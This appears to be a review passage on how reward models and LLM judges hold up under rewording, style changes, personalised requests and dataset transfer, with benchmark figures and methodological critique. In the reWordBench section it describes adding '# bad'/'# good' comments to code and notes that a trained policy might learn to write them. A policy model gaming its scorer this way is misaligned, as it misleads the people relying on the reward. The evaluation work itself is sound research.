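In *reWordBench*, Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) applied 28 transformations to RewardBench, a widely used collection of preference pairs for testing reward models. Most of their tests changed the style of both responses in a pair. Some transformations follow fixed templates, such as putting ten quotation marks on each side of a text. Others imitate the noise of ordinary use, including paraphrases, typing errors and text that has gone through speech recognition. The rest target code, mathematics or safety. They tested seven scalar reward models and three generative judges, all near the top of the RewardBench rankings in December 2024.

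The quotation marks did almost no harm. Paraphrasing did more, even though the paraphrasing model was told to keep the style and the exact meaning. It lowered accuracy from 91% to 75% for a Skywork model with 8 billion parameters, and from 88% to 80% for internlm2-20b-reward.

One test swaps letters for others that look identical but have different computer codes, such as the Latin and Cyrillic "e". The Skywork model dropped from 90% to 59%, and internlm2-20b-reward from 88% to 53%. A person reading the text would notice no change, so the whole loss comes from the way the models process text and not from a shift in human taste.

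The largest drop came from adding comments to programs, which don't change what the programs do. Wu and colleagues added "# bad" after every line of the correct program and "# good" after every line of the faulty one. One 3-billion-parameter reward model fell from 96% to 10%, and all ten models lost at least 35 points. When both programs got "# bad", the 3-billion-parameter model fell only to 90%, so the drop came almost entirely from the contrast between the labels rather than from clutter in the code. Wu and colleagues describe this test as adversarial, and ordinary users would rarely write such comments, but a policy trained to raise its score might well learn to write them.

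Unmatched formatting also inflated some of the original scores. In every mathematics item in RewardBench, the preferred solution puts its final answer in a box and the rejected one puts it under an "Answer" heading, so a scorer could get all of these items right from the format alone. When Wu and colleagues swapped the two formats, the Skywork model's score fell from 95% to 73%, which means that part of its original score came from the format. The score of internlm2-20b-reward stayed at about 95%.

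Irrelevant changes can also raise accuracy. QRM-Llama3.1-8B's accuracy rose from 70% to 91% when "# bad" followed each line of both programs. The scalar model with the highest accuracy on the original items lost first place under 18 of the 28 transformations, so a developer choosing a reward model by its benchmark score could easily choose the wrong one for a different style of text.

### Measuring confidence as well as accuracy

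Accuracy changes only when a ranking flips. If a rewrite shrinks the right answer's lead from 3 points to 0.5, the ranking stays the same, but the Bradley-Terry probability that the right answer is better falls from 95% to 62%. *Reward Auditor* (Zang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) therefore tracks this probability, which it calls the model's confidence, for each pair before and after a rewrite.

They then test whether the average drop could be due to chance. If the rewrite had no systematic effect, each pair's confidence would be as likely to rise as to fall. So they flip the signs of the individual changes at random, recalculate the test statistic, and repeat this many times. If 4 of 999 random versions show a drop at least as large as the real one, the p-value is (4 + 1)/(999 + 1), or 0.005. They also report an effect size, which is the average drop divided by the standard deviation of the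 changes. Because running ten tests per model would produce some false alarms, they adjust for the number of tests.

Five of their ten changes affect the user's prompt, for example by adding a meaningless username or web link. The other five affect the answers, through synonyms, greater length, Markdown, translation, or translation with added structure. Zang and colleagues applied all ten to the chat questions from RM-Bench and tested 26 reward models. These are some of the effect sizes, with an asterisk for a statistically significant drop:

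| Reward model | Username in prompt | Longer answers | Markdown | Synonyms | Translation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| tulu-2-dpo-13b | −0.105 | 0.089 | 0.081 | −0.045 | −0.081 |
| FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM-v0.1 | 0.502* | −0.069 | 0.013 | 0.328* | 0.550* |
| SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct | −0.163 | 0.774* | 0.906* | 0.266* | 0.458* |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | −0.102 | 0.002 | 0.312* | −0.221 | 0.229* |

FsfairX's confidence fell when a random username appeared after the question, but longer answers did not measurably hurt the model. SOLAR showed the opposite pattern. Such differences make it hard to call a reward model simply robust or fragile.

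Going by the paper's asterisks, 22 of the 26 models showed a significant drop under at least one change, and 15 did under changes of both kinds, although the paper's text gives the second figure as 21. Translation harmed all 22, synonyms harmed 20, and making the answers longer harmed only four. The test is defined as rewriting both answers in a pair, so a bonus for length would largely cancel, which may explain the apparent contrast with RM-Bench.

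The same reasoning helps explain why tulu-2-dpo-13b was one of four models with no significant drop under any of the ten changes, even though Liu and colleagues had found that it depended very strongly on style, scoring 37.7% on the Hard split and 86.9% on the Easy one. Its confidence stays about the same when both answers change together, but it often ranks the wrong answer higher when only that answer is elaborate. The Hard score also averages over four subjects, while the audit here used only chat.

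Another of the four, Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2, did badly in reWordBench. Paraphrasing lowered its score from 83% to 68%, and most kinds of typing error lowered it by 11 to 19 points. Wu and colleagues put typing errors in both the prompt and the answers, whereas Zang and colleagues put them only in the prompt. A result that isn't statistically significant also doesn't rule out damage. Three of this model's effect sizes were between 0.18 and 0.20, larger than some that counted as significant in other models.

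The Qwen model in the table is a generative judge. It was instructed to ignore formatting, length and language completely, but Markdown and translation still lowered its confidence.

There is some evidence that these weaknesses affect models trained with the scorers. Zang and colleagues used each of ten reward models to train two chatbots, one on clean material and one on rewritten material. The greater a reward model's measured risk, the worse the chatbot trained on rewritten material did against the other, with a rank correlation of −0.88. The change in accuracy predicted this much less well, at −0.26. However, they had picked five low-risk and five high-risk reward models, and leaving out the middle tends to make a correlation look stronger. Liu and colleagues found a weaker correlation of 0.55 between RM-Bench scores and the performance of trained models (p = 0.07).

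### Why some reward models depend more on exact words

A reward model's design also affects how it handles rewording. *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) compares scalar reward models with implicit ones, which score an answer by how much more probable training has made it. Both kinds can be trained from the same language model with the same data and loss.

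If only the scalar model's scoring layer trains, one training step on a preference pair changes the score of a new text by

step size × (similarity to the preferred answer − similarity to the rejected answer),

where the similarities compare the network's internal representations of the whole texts. The step size is larger when the model currently ranks the pair badly. Language models tend to give texts with similar meanings similar representations, so a paraphrase of the preferred answer usually gains as well, even if it has no words in common with the original.

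The implicit model has no such layer, and its score depends on the probabilities of particular words. Suppose a model can answer a question with "Yes", "Certainly", "No" or "Never", and initially gives them probabilities of 50%, 30%, 10% and 10%. Training on a pair in which "Yes" beats "No" might change these to 75.7%, 16.7%, 2.0% and 5.6%. "Yes" now scores about 2 points more than "No", as intended. But "Certainly" and "Never" have both fallen to 56% of their starting probability, so their scores are equal and the model has not learned which of them agrees with the question.

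Razin and colleagues prove that this happens in general for one-word answers when the internal representations stay fixed. The implicit model gets exactly 50% accuracy on pairs of new words, however long it trains, while the scalar model can rank them correctly if the representations separate them well. For longer answers, training may even lower the implicit model's score for a paraphrase of the preferred answer. This can happen when the paraphrase uses a different word where the training answer's word would also have fitted, because raising the probability of the training answer's word can lower the probability of the paraphrase's word.

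Razin and colleagues showed this effect very clearly in an experiment where they wrote four replies that agreed with a statement and four that disagreed, then trained scalar and implicit models to prefer agreement. Both kinds of model reached 100% accuracy on the original replies. On paraphrases, the scalar models stayed at 100%, but the implicit models fell to about 2%. The implicit models had learned a preference between exact wordings, and when the wording changed they almost always preferred disagreement.

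Razin and colleagues tested another possible cause, that an implicit model has a harder job because it must learn to write good answers as well as recognise them. They used routes through a network of points that visit each point once and return to the start, which are much easier to check than to find. The implicit models recognised valid routes with 99.3% accuracy, slightly better than the scalar ones, but produced no valid routes.

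The differences were smaller with realistic data. Razin and colleagues trained both kinds of reward model from six language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. They trained some on UltraFeedback, a general chat dataset labeled by an AI system, and others on mathematics. The table gives average pairwise accuracy in percent.

| Training data | Test data | Scalar | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | New items from the same dataset | 75.2 | 64.6 |
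| Chat | The same items, paraphrased or translated | 66.5 | 60.2 |
| Chat | Mathematics and code | 62.1 | 72.0 |
| Mathematics | New items from the same dataset | 97.1 | 97.2 |
| Mathematics | Mathematics items from RewardBench | 98.8 | 51.5 |
| Mathematics | Chat and code | 50.5 | 51.7 |

Among models trained on chat, the scalar models lost more than the implicit models when answers were reworded, 8.7 points against 4.4, but they had started far enough ahead to keep their lead. The mathematics-trained models differ far more, at 98.8% and 51.5% on RewardBench items. That comparison needs some caution, because Wu and colleagues found that these items have boxed answers on one side and "Answer" headings on the other. A scorer that had learned to favour boxes could get nearly all of them right.

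The order reverses when models trained on chat judge mathematics and code, with the implicit models 10 points better than the scalar ones. A scalar model's advantage comes from representing a paraphrase much like the original. A proof isn't a close paraphrase of any chat answer, so in theory the advantage should disappear. The theory doesn't explain why the implicit models do better, and Razin and colleagues leave the reason open. Formatting could be involved here too, since the test includes the RewardBench mathematics items, but nobody has shown that it is. The reversal also doesn't always happen, as both kinds of model did little better than guessing on chat and code when they were trained on mathematics.

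Liu and colleagues also found that implicit models did better than scalar ones. They compared one model of each kind on each of four preference datasets, and the implicit model scored 2 to 5 points higher on RM-Bench every time. Three of the four subjects in RM-Bench are code, mathematics and safety, so this may be another case where the subject changes along with the wording. The implicit models scored each answer by comparing its probability with its probability under the original model. Without that comparison, they did worse than the scalar models on all four datasets.

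### When the rewrite changes the answer

Language models do most of the rewriting in these studies, and they don't always keep the content. In one example from Zang and colleagues, the original answer correctly works out that if a month begins on a Monday, its twenty-third day is a Tuesday. The longer version miscounts and gets Wednesday. In another, the original calls a Danish pork dish "roast beef", and the version with synonyms removes the error. A scorer may therefore be right to judge such a rewrite differently from the original.

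Paraphrasing errors matter more when the measured drop is small. If paraphrasing reversed the correct ranking in 5% of pairs, a perfect scorer would appear to lose 5 points. That would be a large part of internlm2-20b-reward's 8-point drop in reWordBench, but a small part of the 31 points the Skywork model lost when letters were replaced with lookalikes, a change made without a language model. Wu and colleagues checked a small sample of their paraphrases by hand and found them reasonable, but they don't guarantee that every paraphrase kept the original meaning.

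RM-Bench has a similar problem because its concise answers are summaries. In mathematics, the average right answer shrinks from 500 tokens (the words and word pieces that language models process) to 319, so some of the working must be left out. In two of the three Hard pairings, the right answer is the summarised one. It loses content along with style, so part of the low Hard score could be a penalty for missing explanation. The third pairing is a fairer test of formatting because it compares a plain right answer with a wrong one in Markdown. The lengths still differ somewhat, and in the chat questions the wrong detailed answers are about 16% longer than the right ones in the same style.

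These tests also cover a narrow range of styles. Researchers have tested length, Markdown, synonyms, typing errors and a handful of other cues because they already suspected that these affect scores. A scorer could pass all these tests and still rely on another cue, such as a confident tone. Most of the rewritten answers also come from a few chat models. The concise answers in RM-Bench, for example, are summaries written by GPT-4o, which may differ from a human expert's terse replies.

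## Tests that change which style people want

Tests such as RM-Bench count it as an error when style changes a scorer's ranking. They can't show whether the ranking changes when it should, such as when a lawyer and a youth worker preparing a workshop for teenagers ask the same question about armed robbery.

That is harder to test because there is no answer key, as there is for a mathematics problem. Someone has to decide which of four correct explanations suits a youth worker.

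### One RMGAP instance from start to finish

Zhou and Li left that decision mostly to language models when they built their benchmark, RMGAP. It has 1,097 instances: 397 chat questions, 253 writing tasks, 225 reasoning problems, and 222 safety questions that sound dangerous but are harmless. The armed-robbery question is one of the safety questions.

The process starts with only the question. A program picks four style profiles, each of which sets a level on five style scales, including formality and structure. A language model writes an answer to fit each profile. To keep the answers distinct, any two profiles should differ by a total of at least 8 levels across the five scales. Answers 1 and 2 below differ by 17, but answers 2 and 4 differ by only 6, so the published example breaks this rule.

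| Answer | Main features of its style | Request it should win |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Highly formal, terse, strictly objective | A precise definition for documents in a criminal case |
| 2 | Casual, wordy, highly subjective | An explanation for teenagers at a safety workshop |
| 3 | Informal, medium length, fragmented | The basics, without jargon, for someone new to the idea |
| 4 | Highly formal, wordy, tightly structured | A detailed legal analysis of the offence and its penalties |

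A language model reads all four answers and then, for each one, writes a request that should make it the best choice. Each request also has two rewordings. For example, a user who is preparing legal documentation in one version is drafting legal filings in another.

The scorer then rates all four answers under each of the 12 requests, and each time it should rate the intended answer above the other three. The instance therefore gives 36 comparisons and 12 best-of-four choices.

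A scorer that ignored the request would do no better than guessing here, however good its general taste. If it always ranks answer 1 above answer 2, it is right when the lawyer asks and wrong when the youth worker asks. The same holds for every other pair, so its pairwise accuracy is exactly 50%. It also gives the same answer the top score for all four users, which is right for only one of them, so its best-of-four accuracy is 25%.

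### How well scorers follow the request

Zhou and Li tested 24 scorers. The highest pairwise accuracy was 69.97%, from Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, a scalar reward model with 8 billion parameters. The highest best-of-four accuracy was 49.27%, from Qwen3-235B, a general language model almost 30 times larger, which they prompted to rank the four answers.

Each pair of answers appears under two requests that call for opposite rankings. A scorer gets both right if it reverses its ranking correctly, and one right if it ranks the same answer higher both times. If it never reverses the wrong way, a pairwise accuracy of 70% means that it reverses correctly for 40% of pairs and keeps the same ranking for the other 60%.

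| Scorer | Chat | Writing | Reasoning | Safety | Best-of-four, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B (scalar) | 73.1 | 67.7 | 65.9 | 73.2 | 49.2 |
| Qwen3-235B (ranks all four) | 72.2 | 65.6 | 70.6 | 70.7 | 49.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B (answers yes or no) | 70.9 | 62.4 | 65.7 | 67.9 | 43.8 |
| Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-8B-RM (scalar) | 65.1 | 62.4 | 59.2 | 63.9 | 39.3 |
| Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-8B-DPO (implicit) | 56.4 | 56.0 | 54.1 | 55.0 | 31.1 |

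The first four columns of figures are pairwise accuracies in percent. Reasoning was the hardest subject for most scalar models, including the best one, whose best-of-four accuracy was 42.0% in reasoning and 45.2% in writing. Zhou and Li suggest that proofs and code leave less room for differences in style. If so, people might also struggle to tell which proof suits which request. Writing was the hardest subject for most generative judges. Writing answers average 1,454 tokens, compared with 512 for reasoning answers, and Zhou and Li think the extra variation in wording and formatting may distract the judges.

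Zhou and Li also measured consistency, the share of cases in which a scorer puts the four answers in exactly the same order under all three wordings of a request. Random orders would match about 0.2% of the time. The best scalar model reached 58.0%, but Qwen3-235B reached only 16.3%. Some of Qwen3-235B's inconsistency may come from the order in which it saw the answers, because they were also shuffled before being shown to the ranking judges, and many judges are sensitive to order.

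High consistency alone doesn't show that a model adapts to the request, because a scorer that ignored the request would be 100% consistent. The two implicit models in the test had consistency of 56% and 59%, about the same as the best scalar model, but their pairwise accuracy was only about 55%. One would expect this pattern from scorers that mostly keep the same ranking whatever the user asks for.

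The generative judges were at a disadvantage because their instructions mentioned relevance, factuality and helpfulness but not audience or style, and all four answers were meant to be relevant and factual. Some judges gave each answer a whole number from 1 to 10, and the benchmark counts ties as errors. This probably explains why one of them got only 30%, far below what guessing would get.

*From Coarse to Fine (2026)*, which tests how well scorers track detailed requirements in writing tasks, gives some evidence that training can help. On the measure that separated the scorers most, people scored 79.4, while two reward models from the Skywork-Reward-V2 series scored 32.9 and 45.3. A 7-billion-parameter reward model trained for the task scored 78.0, but Qwen2.5-72B scored 78.7 as a judge with no such training.

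### Creative writing

RMGAP's requests describe what the user needs, but people who ask for a short story rarely say what would make it good, so the scorer has to predict what readers like. *Beyond Correctness* (Ying, Li and colleagues, 2025) tests this with WritingPreferenceBench, a benchmark in which people chose the better text.

Twenty language models responded to each writing request, and a filter removed about 15% of the texts because they contained errors or didn't follow the request. Trained annotators scored the rest from 0 to 3, where 2 means competent but predictable and 3 means original and good enough to publish. A pair of texts entered the benchmark only if at least two of three annotators favoured the same text, the scores differed by at least one point, and the lengths were not too far apart. This left 1,200 English and 600 Chinese pairs in eight genres.

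The texts were only loosely matched on length. The preferred English texts average 1,450 words and the others 840, although the medians are closer, at about 960 and 790. A scorer that favours long texts may therefore have had some advantage, but most scorers still did badly.

| Type of scorer | English: mean (range) | Chinese: mean (range) |
|---|---|---|
| Scalar reward models (4) | 52.3 (46.8–62.6) | 53.1 (51.2–55.6) |
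| Generative reward models that reason first (3) | 67.0 (56.8–81.8) | 62.1 (50.3–73.3) |
| General language models as judges (14) | 55.5 (46.4–68.7) | 52.0 (42.0–62.7) |

The scalar models averaged 52.7% over both languages. Two of the four models have identical English scores in seven of the eight genres, which suggests a copying error, but leaving out both scores raises the average to only 54.7%.

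Ying and colleagues contrast this average with 81.8% for generative reward models that write out their reasoning before choosing. But 81.8% is one model's score in English, and the three models of this kind average 64.6% over both languages. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training (2026)* reports 59.8% for the same model, although its score for a closely related model is within a point of Ying and colleagues' figure. If 59.8% is right, the best English scores are 62.5% for a generative model and 62.6% for a scalar one. The generative models would still average about 60%, against 52% for the scalar models.

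*Rewarding Creativity (2026)* provides better evidence for reasoning before judging, using stories labelled by experts. A 32-billion-parameter generative reward model trained to judge stories scored 68.3% and a 7-billion-parameter version scored 64.5%, while a Bradley-Terry reward model scored 54.1%.

Ying and colleagues also found large differences between genres. A reward model built for mathematics got 18.2% on Chinese poetry and 61.5% on Chinese role-play. They interpret such differences as a sign that scorers learn separate rules of thumb for each genre instead of a general sense of good writing. However, the Chinese poetry test apparently had only 11 pairs, since nearly all its scores are multiples of one eleventh, so 18.2% means 2 correct answers. Random guessing would score that low about 3% of the time, and the benchmark reports more than 300 such scores. Differences between broader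 genres are more convincing. For example, DeepSeek-R1 got 61.7% on English promotional writing but 40.8% on English fiction.

More recent judges haven't done much better. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) tested a range of models on a sample of the same pairs. Accuracy ranged from 51% to 64%, with GPT-5.2 at 53% and GLM-5.1 at 59%. Only GPT-5.2 became clearly more accurate when given written criteria.

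Chen and colleagues showed each pair in both orders, and swapping the texts changed the verdict on 11% of pairs for Kimi-K2.6 and 79% for GPT-4o-mini. A judge that picks by position is right in one order and wrong in the other, which pulls its accuracy towards 50%. DeepSeek-V4-Flash changed its verdict on 62% of pairs and had an accuracy of 58.4%, so it must have matched human taste on about 72% of the pairs where order made no difference (0.62 × 0.5 + 0.38 × 0.72 ≈ 0.58). Kimi-K2.6 had the most stable verdicts, but by the same arithmetic it matched human taste on only about 57% of such pairs.

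### One person's needs

*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tests whether scorers can match individual users' preferences. It has 2,830 questions, each from a different user. Each question comes with the user's past posts and a list of points that the user would want an answer to cover. For example, one user is bored with their PhD and asks whether to tell their supervisor. The list for that question includes communication with the supervisor and the effect on productivity.

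Gemini-3-Flash wrote two answers to each question, one to cover the listed points and one to avoid them. The preferred answer to the PhD student recommends talking openly with the supervisor about changing direction. The rejected answer recommends moving the research towards more interesting topics and doesn't mention talking to the supervisor. The answers differ much more in content than in tone, so this tests preference shift but only partly tests style.

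Gemini-3-Flash was also the most accurate scorer, with 72.4% on arts and entertainment, 75.9% on lifestyle and 75.5% on society and culture. The best results from other scorers were 67.8%, 71.7% and 75.0%, in the same order. Having written the answers may have helped Gemini-3-Flash score them.

These scorers beat guessing even though they saw only the question and the two answers, without the user's history. Ma and colleagues explain that many personal wishes are also common ones. Most people who ask whether to tell a supervisor something probably want advice about talking to the supervisor. Another possible reason is that the preferred answers were also more helpful in general. Human raters gave them an average of 4.9 to 5.0 out of 5 for general helpfulness, compared with 4.3 to 4.6 for the rejected ones.

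Each question has only one user, so a scorer never has to reverse its ranking of two answers. A scorer with a fixed general taste can therefore do well on this benchmark, though it would get exactly 50% on RMGAP.

With the list of wanted points, Gemini-3-Flash reached 98% to 99% accuracy. In practice, a scorer would have to infer those points from the user's history. Adding the raw history to the input of ordinary reward models made them less accurate. When Ma and colleagues trained a separate model to predict the list from the history, they recovered the lost accuracy and often exceeded the accuracy reached without any history.

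Ma and colleagues also tested whether style alone could identify the preferred answer. They trained simple classifiers on the frequencies of 150 function words such as "the" and "of", or on features such as sentence length and punctuation. These classifiers picked the preferred answer 61% to 65% of the time. Ma and colleagues conclude that style doesn't reliably identify the preferred answer, but the classifiers did clearly better than guessing and not much worse than many of the scorers. Unlike an ordinary reward model, though, the classifiers were trained on the benchmark's own answers, so they could learn which habits of wording go with the preferred ones.

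In their other, stronger check, they had a different language model rewrite every answer while keeping its meaning, and the accuracy of six scalar reward models changed by at most 2.1 percentage points. Those models evidently didn't depend on Gemini's exact wording.

Accuracy on the benchmark only weakly predicted how useful a reward model would be. When Ma and colleagues used the same six models to select a small chatbot's answers, the rank correlation between accuracy and the quality of the selected answers was 0.26. The least accurate model's selections ranked second in quality.

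### Who decided what people want

Language models wrote the answers in all three benchmarks, so the styles may be less varied than in human writing. More seriously, the models may also have labeled which answer people would prefer.

This objection applies most strongly to RMGAP. Two language models reviewed each set of answers and requests, a third settled disagreements, and Zhou and Li inspected a random 20% of the instances by hand. One of the reviewers, DeepSeek-V3.2, was also among the scorers tested. Zhou and Li don't report how often people pick the intended answer for a request, so it's unclear how far below human performance 49% is.

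In the armed-robbery example, the request for the teenagers' workshop asks for an explanation that covers the possible consequences of the crime. Answer 2, the casual one that the test counts as correct, doesn't mention any punishment, while answer 4, which is formal, mentions long prison sentences. A scorer that put answer 4 first would be marked wrong, even though it might be responding to something the user asked for. A youth worker might still prefer the casual answer, but no youth workers were asked which they preferred.

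People chose between the texts in WritingPreferenceBench, and the rules for keeping a pair removed most of the close calls. The low scores are therefore unlikely to come from arbitrary labels. But only four annotators judged the English texts and seven the Chinese ones, and all were trained on the same scoring guide, so other readers might value different qualities.

Ma and colleagues did the most extensive human checking. Five annotators rated all 5,660 answers, and a final checker sent faulty ones back for rewriting. The preferred answers averaged 4.8 to 4.9 out of 5 for covering the user's listed points, and the rejected ones averaged 1.4 to 1.5. These ratings confirm that the answers follow or avoid the lists as intended. But the annotators were not the users who had asked the questions, and those users might have chosen differently.

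### Ignoring style and following it

A scorer that was completely insensitive to style would have an advantage on RM-Bench but would get only about 50% on RMGAP, where the four answers are meant to have the same content. Another scorer could do well on RMGAP but badly on RM-Bench if it followed every request for a particular style but favoured elaborate answers when the request didn't specify one.

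The two tests conflict less than this suggests. Suppose a score is the sum of three parts: one for content, a fixed bonus for elaborate style, and a 1-point bonus for matching the style the request calls for. If the content is equal and the fixed bonus is 1.5 points, an elaborate answer beats a plain one by 2.5 points when the user wants an elaborate answer and by 0.5 when the user wants a plain one, so the scorer gets only one of the two cases right. If the fixed bonus falls to 0.4, the plain answer wins by 0.6 when the user wants it. Reducing the fixed bonus therefore helps on both tests, but removing all sensitivity to style also removes the bonus for a match, which a scorer needs to do well on RMGAP.

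Some results fit this account. Wang and colleagues found that the Skywork-Reward-V2 series of reward models was the most resistant to length and formatting, and two models from that series have the highest pairwise accuracies among the scalar models on RMGAP. In *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, five generative scorers of similar size rank in the same order on RM-Bench's chat questions as on WritingPreferenceBench.

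Other results suggest that a model can have one of these abilities without the other. Liu and colleagues found that implicit reward models scored 2 to 5 points higher than scalar ones on RM-Bench. On RMGAP, the scalar Tulu 3 model got 62.7% and its implicit counterpart 55.4%. These comparisons use different models, so they don't prove that the implicit design causes the difference. RM-Mistral-7B had the best English score of any scalar model on WritingPreferenceBench, at 62.6%, but got 50.0% on RMGAP. A model with reasonable general taste whose scores didn't depend on the request would produce both results, but a faulty set-up in one of the studies could too.

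Neither RM-Bench nor RMGAP tests what happens when correctness and the requested style conflict. RM-Bench doesn't vary the style the user wants, and RMGAP has no deliberately wrong answers. A lawyer who asked for a terse definition would presumably prefer a wordy correct one to a terse one that misstated the law. The choice would be less obvious if the terse answer had only a minor slip and the correct one ran to several pages. For such cases, a benchmark would need judgements from people who use these definitions.

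## Transfer from one set of human preferences to another

In real use, many things change at once, not just the one that RM-Bench or RMGAP deliberately varies. Researchers imitate these conditions by training a scorer on one preference dataset and testing it on another intended to measure the same quality, such as helpfulness.

The three datasets of helpfulness judgments that Le and colleagues describe differ a great deal. In Anthropic Helpful, people picked the better of two chatbot replies, and the preferred reply averages 56 tokens. In HelpSteer3, the preferred reply averages 389 tokens, the prompts are more than three times as long, and several annotators graded how strongly they preferred one reply. UltraFeedback's labels come from GPT-4, which rated replies on several criteria. Moving a scorer from HelpSteer3 to Anthropic Helpful changes the reply length, prompt length, labeling method,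 and annotators' instructions all at once, so the test is realistic but cannot isolate the effect of style.

### Two early tests

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, trained reward models on people's choices between short summaries of Reddit posts, then tested them on summaries of news articles. A model with 6.7 billion parameters agreed with the labellers on 66.5% of the news pairs, and one with 1.3 billion agreed on 62.4%. Two labellers agreed with each other 66.9% of the time, so the larger model matched a labeller's choices about as often as another labeller did.

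A scorer might still be able to beat 66.9%. If labellers split 79 to 21 on every pair, two of them would agree about 67% of the time, but a scorer that always sided with the majority would match 79% of individual labels. Two labellers would also agree about 67% of the time if a third of the pairs were obvious to everyone and labellers split evenly on the rest, but then no scorer could do better than 67%.

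One reason for the good result may be that the model used a shortcut, favouring longer summaries, that also worked on news. Labellers edited summaries of Reddit posts to improve them. When the improved version was shorter, the larger model scored it higher only 62.6% of the time, while other people preferred it 76.4% of the time. On news, longer summaries also tended to get higher ratings. Labellers gave an article's first three sentences 6.2 out of 7 on average and the dataset's own reference summaries 5.5, partly because the three sentences were 50% longer and covered more.

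*A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models* (LeVine, Pikus and colleagues, 2023) tested one small reward model after machine-translating the prompts (Reddit posts), the responses (summaries) or both into French, Spanish and German. Accuracy was 72.3% on the English originals, 70.3% with translated posts, 65.7% with translated summaries and 64.4% with both. A person who knew the languages would mostly make the same choices, so apart from translation errors this is item shift.

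Changing the prompt may do less harm because both summaries share it, and a scorer can often pick the better one by its fluency, without using the post. Even when LeVine and colleagues replaced the posts with random words, accuracy fell less than they expected. This fits the results on RMGAP, where many scorers kept the same ranking whatever the user asked for. But LeVine and colleagues tested only one model and left changes of style to later work.

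### Which datasets transfer

Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, trained scorers on three datasets and tested each on six. Arena contains conversations from a public site where people compared two chatbots. HH-RLHF is Anthropic's full dataset, which covers both helpfulness and harmlessness. The table gives pairwise accuracies in percent for scalar models with 2 billion parameters. Implicit models did about 3 points worse on unfamiliar datasets.

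| Trained on | Arena | HH-RLHF | UltraFeedback | Nectar | WebGPT | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arena | 74.1 | 54.2 | 66.2 | 67.8 | 59.1 | 58.7 |
| HH-RLHF | 67.4 | 70.4 | 63.9 | 68.9 | 59.5 | 55.2 |
| UltraFeedback | 74.4 | 58.0 | 77.7 | 69.7 | 62.2 | 62.5 |

Some datasets are harder to predict than others, so it makes more sense to compare figures down a column than across a row. In the Arena column, the scorer trained on UltraFeedback matches the one trained on Arena itself, although GPT-4 labelled UltraFeedback and ordinary users labelled Arena. UltraFeedback is several times larger, which may have made up for any difference in taste.

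The transfer from Arena to HH-RLHF was the worst, at 54.2%. Results on RewardBench's safety questions, where the right answer is often a refusal, may help explain why. The Arena-trained scorer got 37.7% on them, well below chance, while the HH-trained one got 74.1%. Arena's users seem to have rewarded chatbots for doing what they asked. If so, a good part of the failure on HH-RLHF is preference shift, because the two groups wanted different responses to dangerous requests.

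Models with 7 billion parameters did somewhat better on unfamiliar datasets, averaging 65% to 69% accuracy, compared with 62% to 66% for the smaller models.

### Six datasets and a weak teacher

Le and colleagues ran a similar test in May 2026, but designed it to imitate a future in which people supervise models more capable than themselves. They trained a small "weak teacher" on half of a dataset's labels, had it label the other half, and trained a larger "strong student" on the teacher's labels. These labels were probabilities, such as a 70% chance that the first reply is better. The teacher and student were either Llama models with 1 and 8 billion parameters or Qwen models with 1.7 and 8 billion.

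They report three measures of gain. Weak-to-Strong Raw Gain is the student's accuracy minus the teacher's on the dataset they trained on. Absolute OOD Gain is the same difference on an unfamiliar dataset, where OOD stands for out-of-distribution. The Net Transfer Score starts from the second figure and subtracts any loss on the first:

Net Transfer Score = Absolute OOD Gain − max(0, teacher's home accuracy − student's home accuracy)

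For example, a Qwen student trained in the basic way on HelpSteer3 scored 72.7% on that dataset, while its teacher scored 75.7%, so the student's raw gain was −3.1 points. On UltraFeedback, the student beat the teacher by 0.2 points, which gives a net score of −2.9.

These measures compare the student only with its teacher. A Llama student trained on HelpSteer3 has an OOD gain of 1.5 points on Anthropic Helpful, but its accuracy there is 54.4%, not much better than guessing. Another Llama student, trained on Anthropic Harmless, has an OOD gain of zero on a dataset called RAIL, where it and its teacher both score 88.5%.

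Le and colleagues trained 8-billion-parameter models on the datasets' own labels, with no weak teacher, and the figures for these models are more useful for assessing transfer. Each cell gives the Llama model's accuracy in percent, then the Qwen model's.

| Trained on | Anthropic Helpful | HelpSteer3 | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Helpful | 72.6 / 71.3 | 67.8 / 65.4 | 71.5 / 75.2 |
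| HelpSteer3 | 61.0 / 58.4 | 79.3 / 79.2 | 73.5 / 71.9 |
| UltraFeedback | 64.7 / 63.0 | 71.3 / 69.7 | 77.3 / 77.4 |

| Trained on | Anthropic Harmless | PKU-SafeRLHF | RAIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Harmless | 72.5 / 72.7 | 92.6 / 93.2 | 90.2 / 87.5 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 64.9 / 64.5 | 89.3 / 88.1 | 81.2 / 81.5 |
| RAIL | 70.2 / 69.6 | 96.5 / 95.3 | 91.1 / 92.0 |

A scorer trained on another dataset trailed one trained on the test dataset by an average of 5.2 points, with a shortfall of 8.4 points for helpfulness and only 2.0 for harmlessness. Most of the loss remains even with the original labels. Using a weak teacher's labels in the basic way added just 1.2 points to the average shortfall, and the method that Le and colleagues propose, which keeps the student's internal representations close to their starting point, cut that addition to 0.2.

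Transfer is weakest from HelpSteer3 to Anthropic Helpful, with accuracy of 58% to 61%. The preferred reply in Anthropic Helpful is the longer one in 59% of pairs, so always picking the longer reply would do about as well as these 8-billion-parameter scorers.

Some transfers between harmlessness datasets work very well. Scorers lose only 1 to 5 points in either direction between Anthropic Harmless and RAIL, which have prompts and replies of similar length. Scorers trained on either dataset even beat PKU-trained scorers on PKU's own test pairs, by 3 to 7 points. RAIL has fewer than 8,000 training pairs and PKU about 27,000, so the amount of data can't explain this. PKU's test pairs may be easy for any scorer that can tell a safe reply from an unsafe one, and scorers trained on PKU may learn something extra that doesn't help. Le and colleagues don't investigate this possibility.

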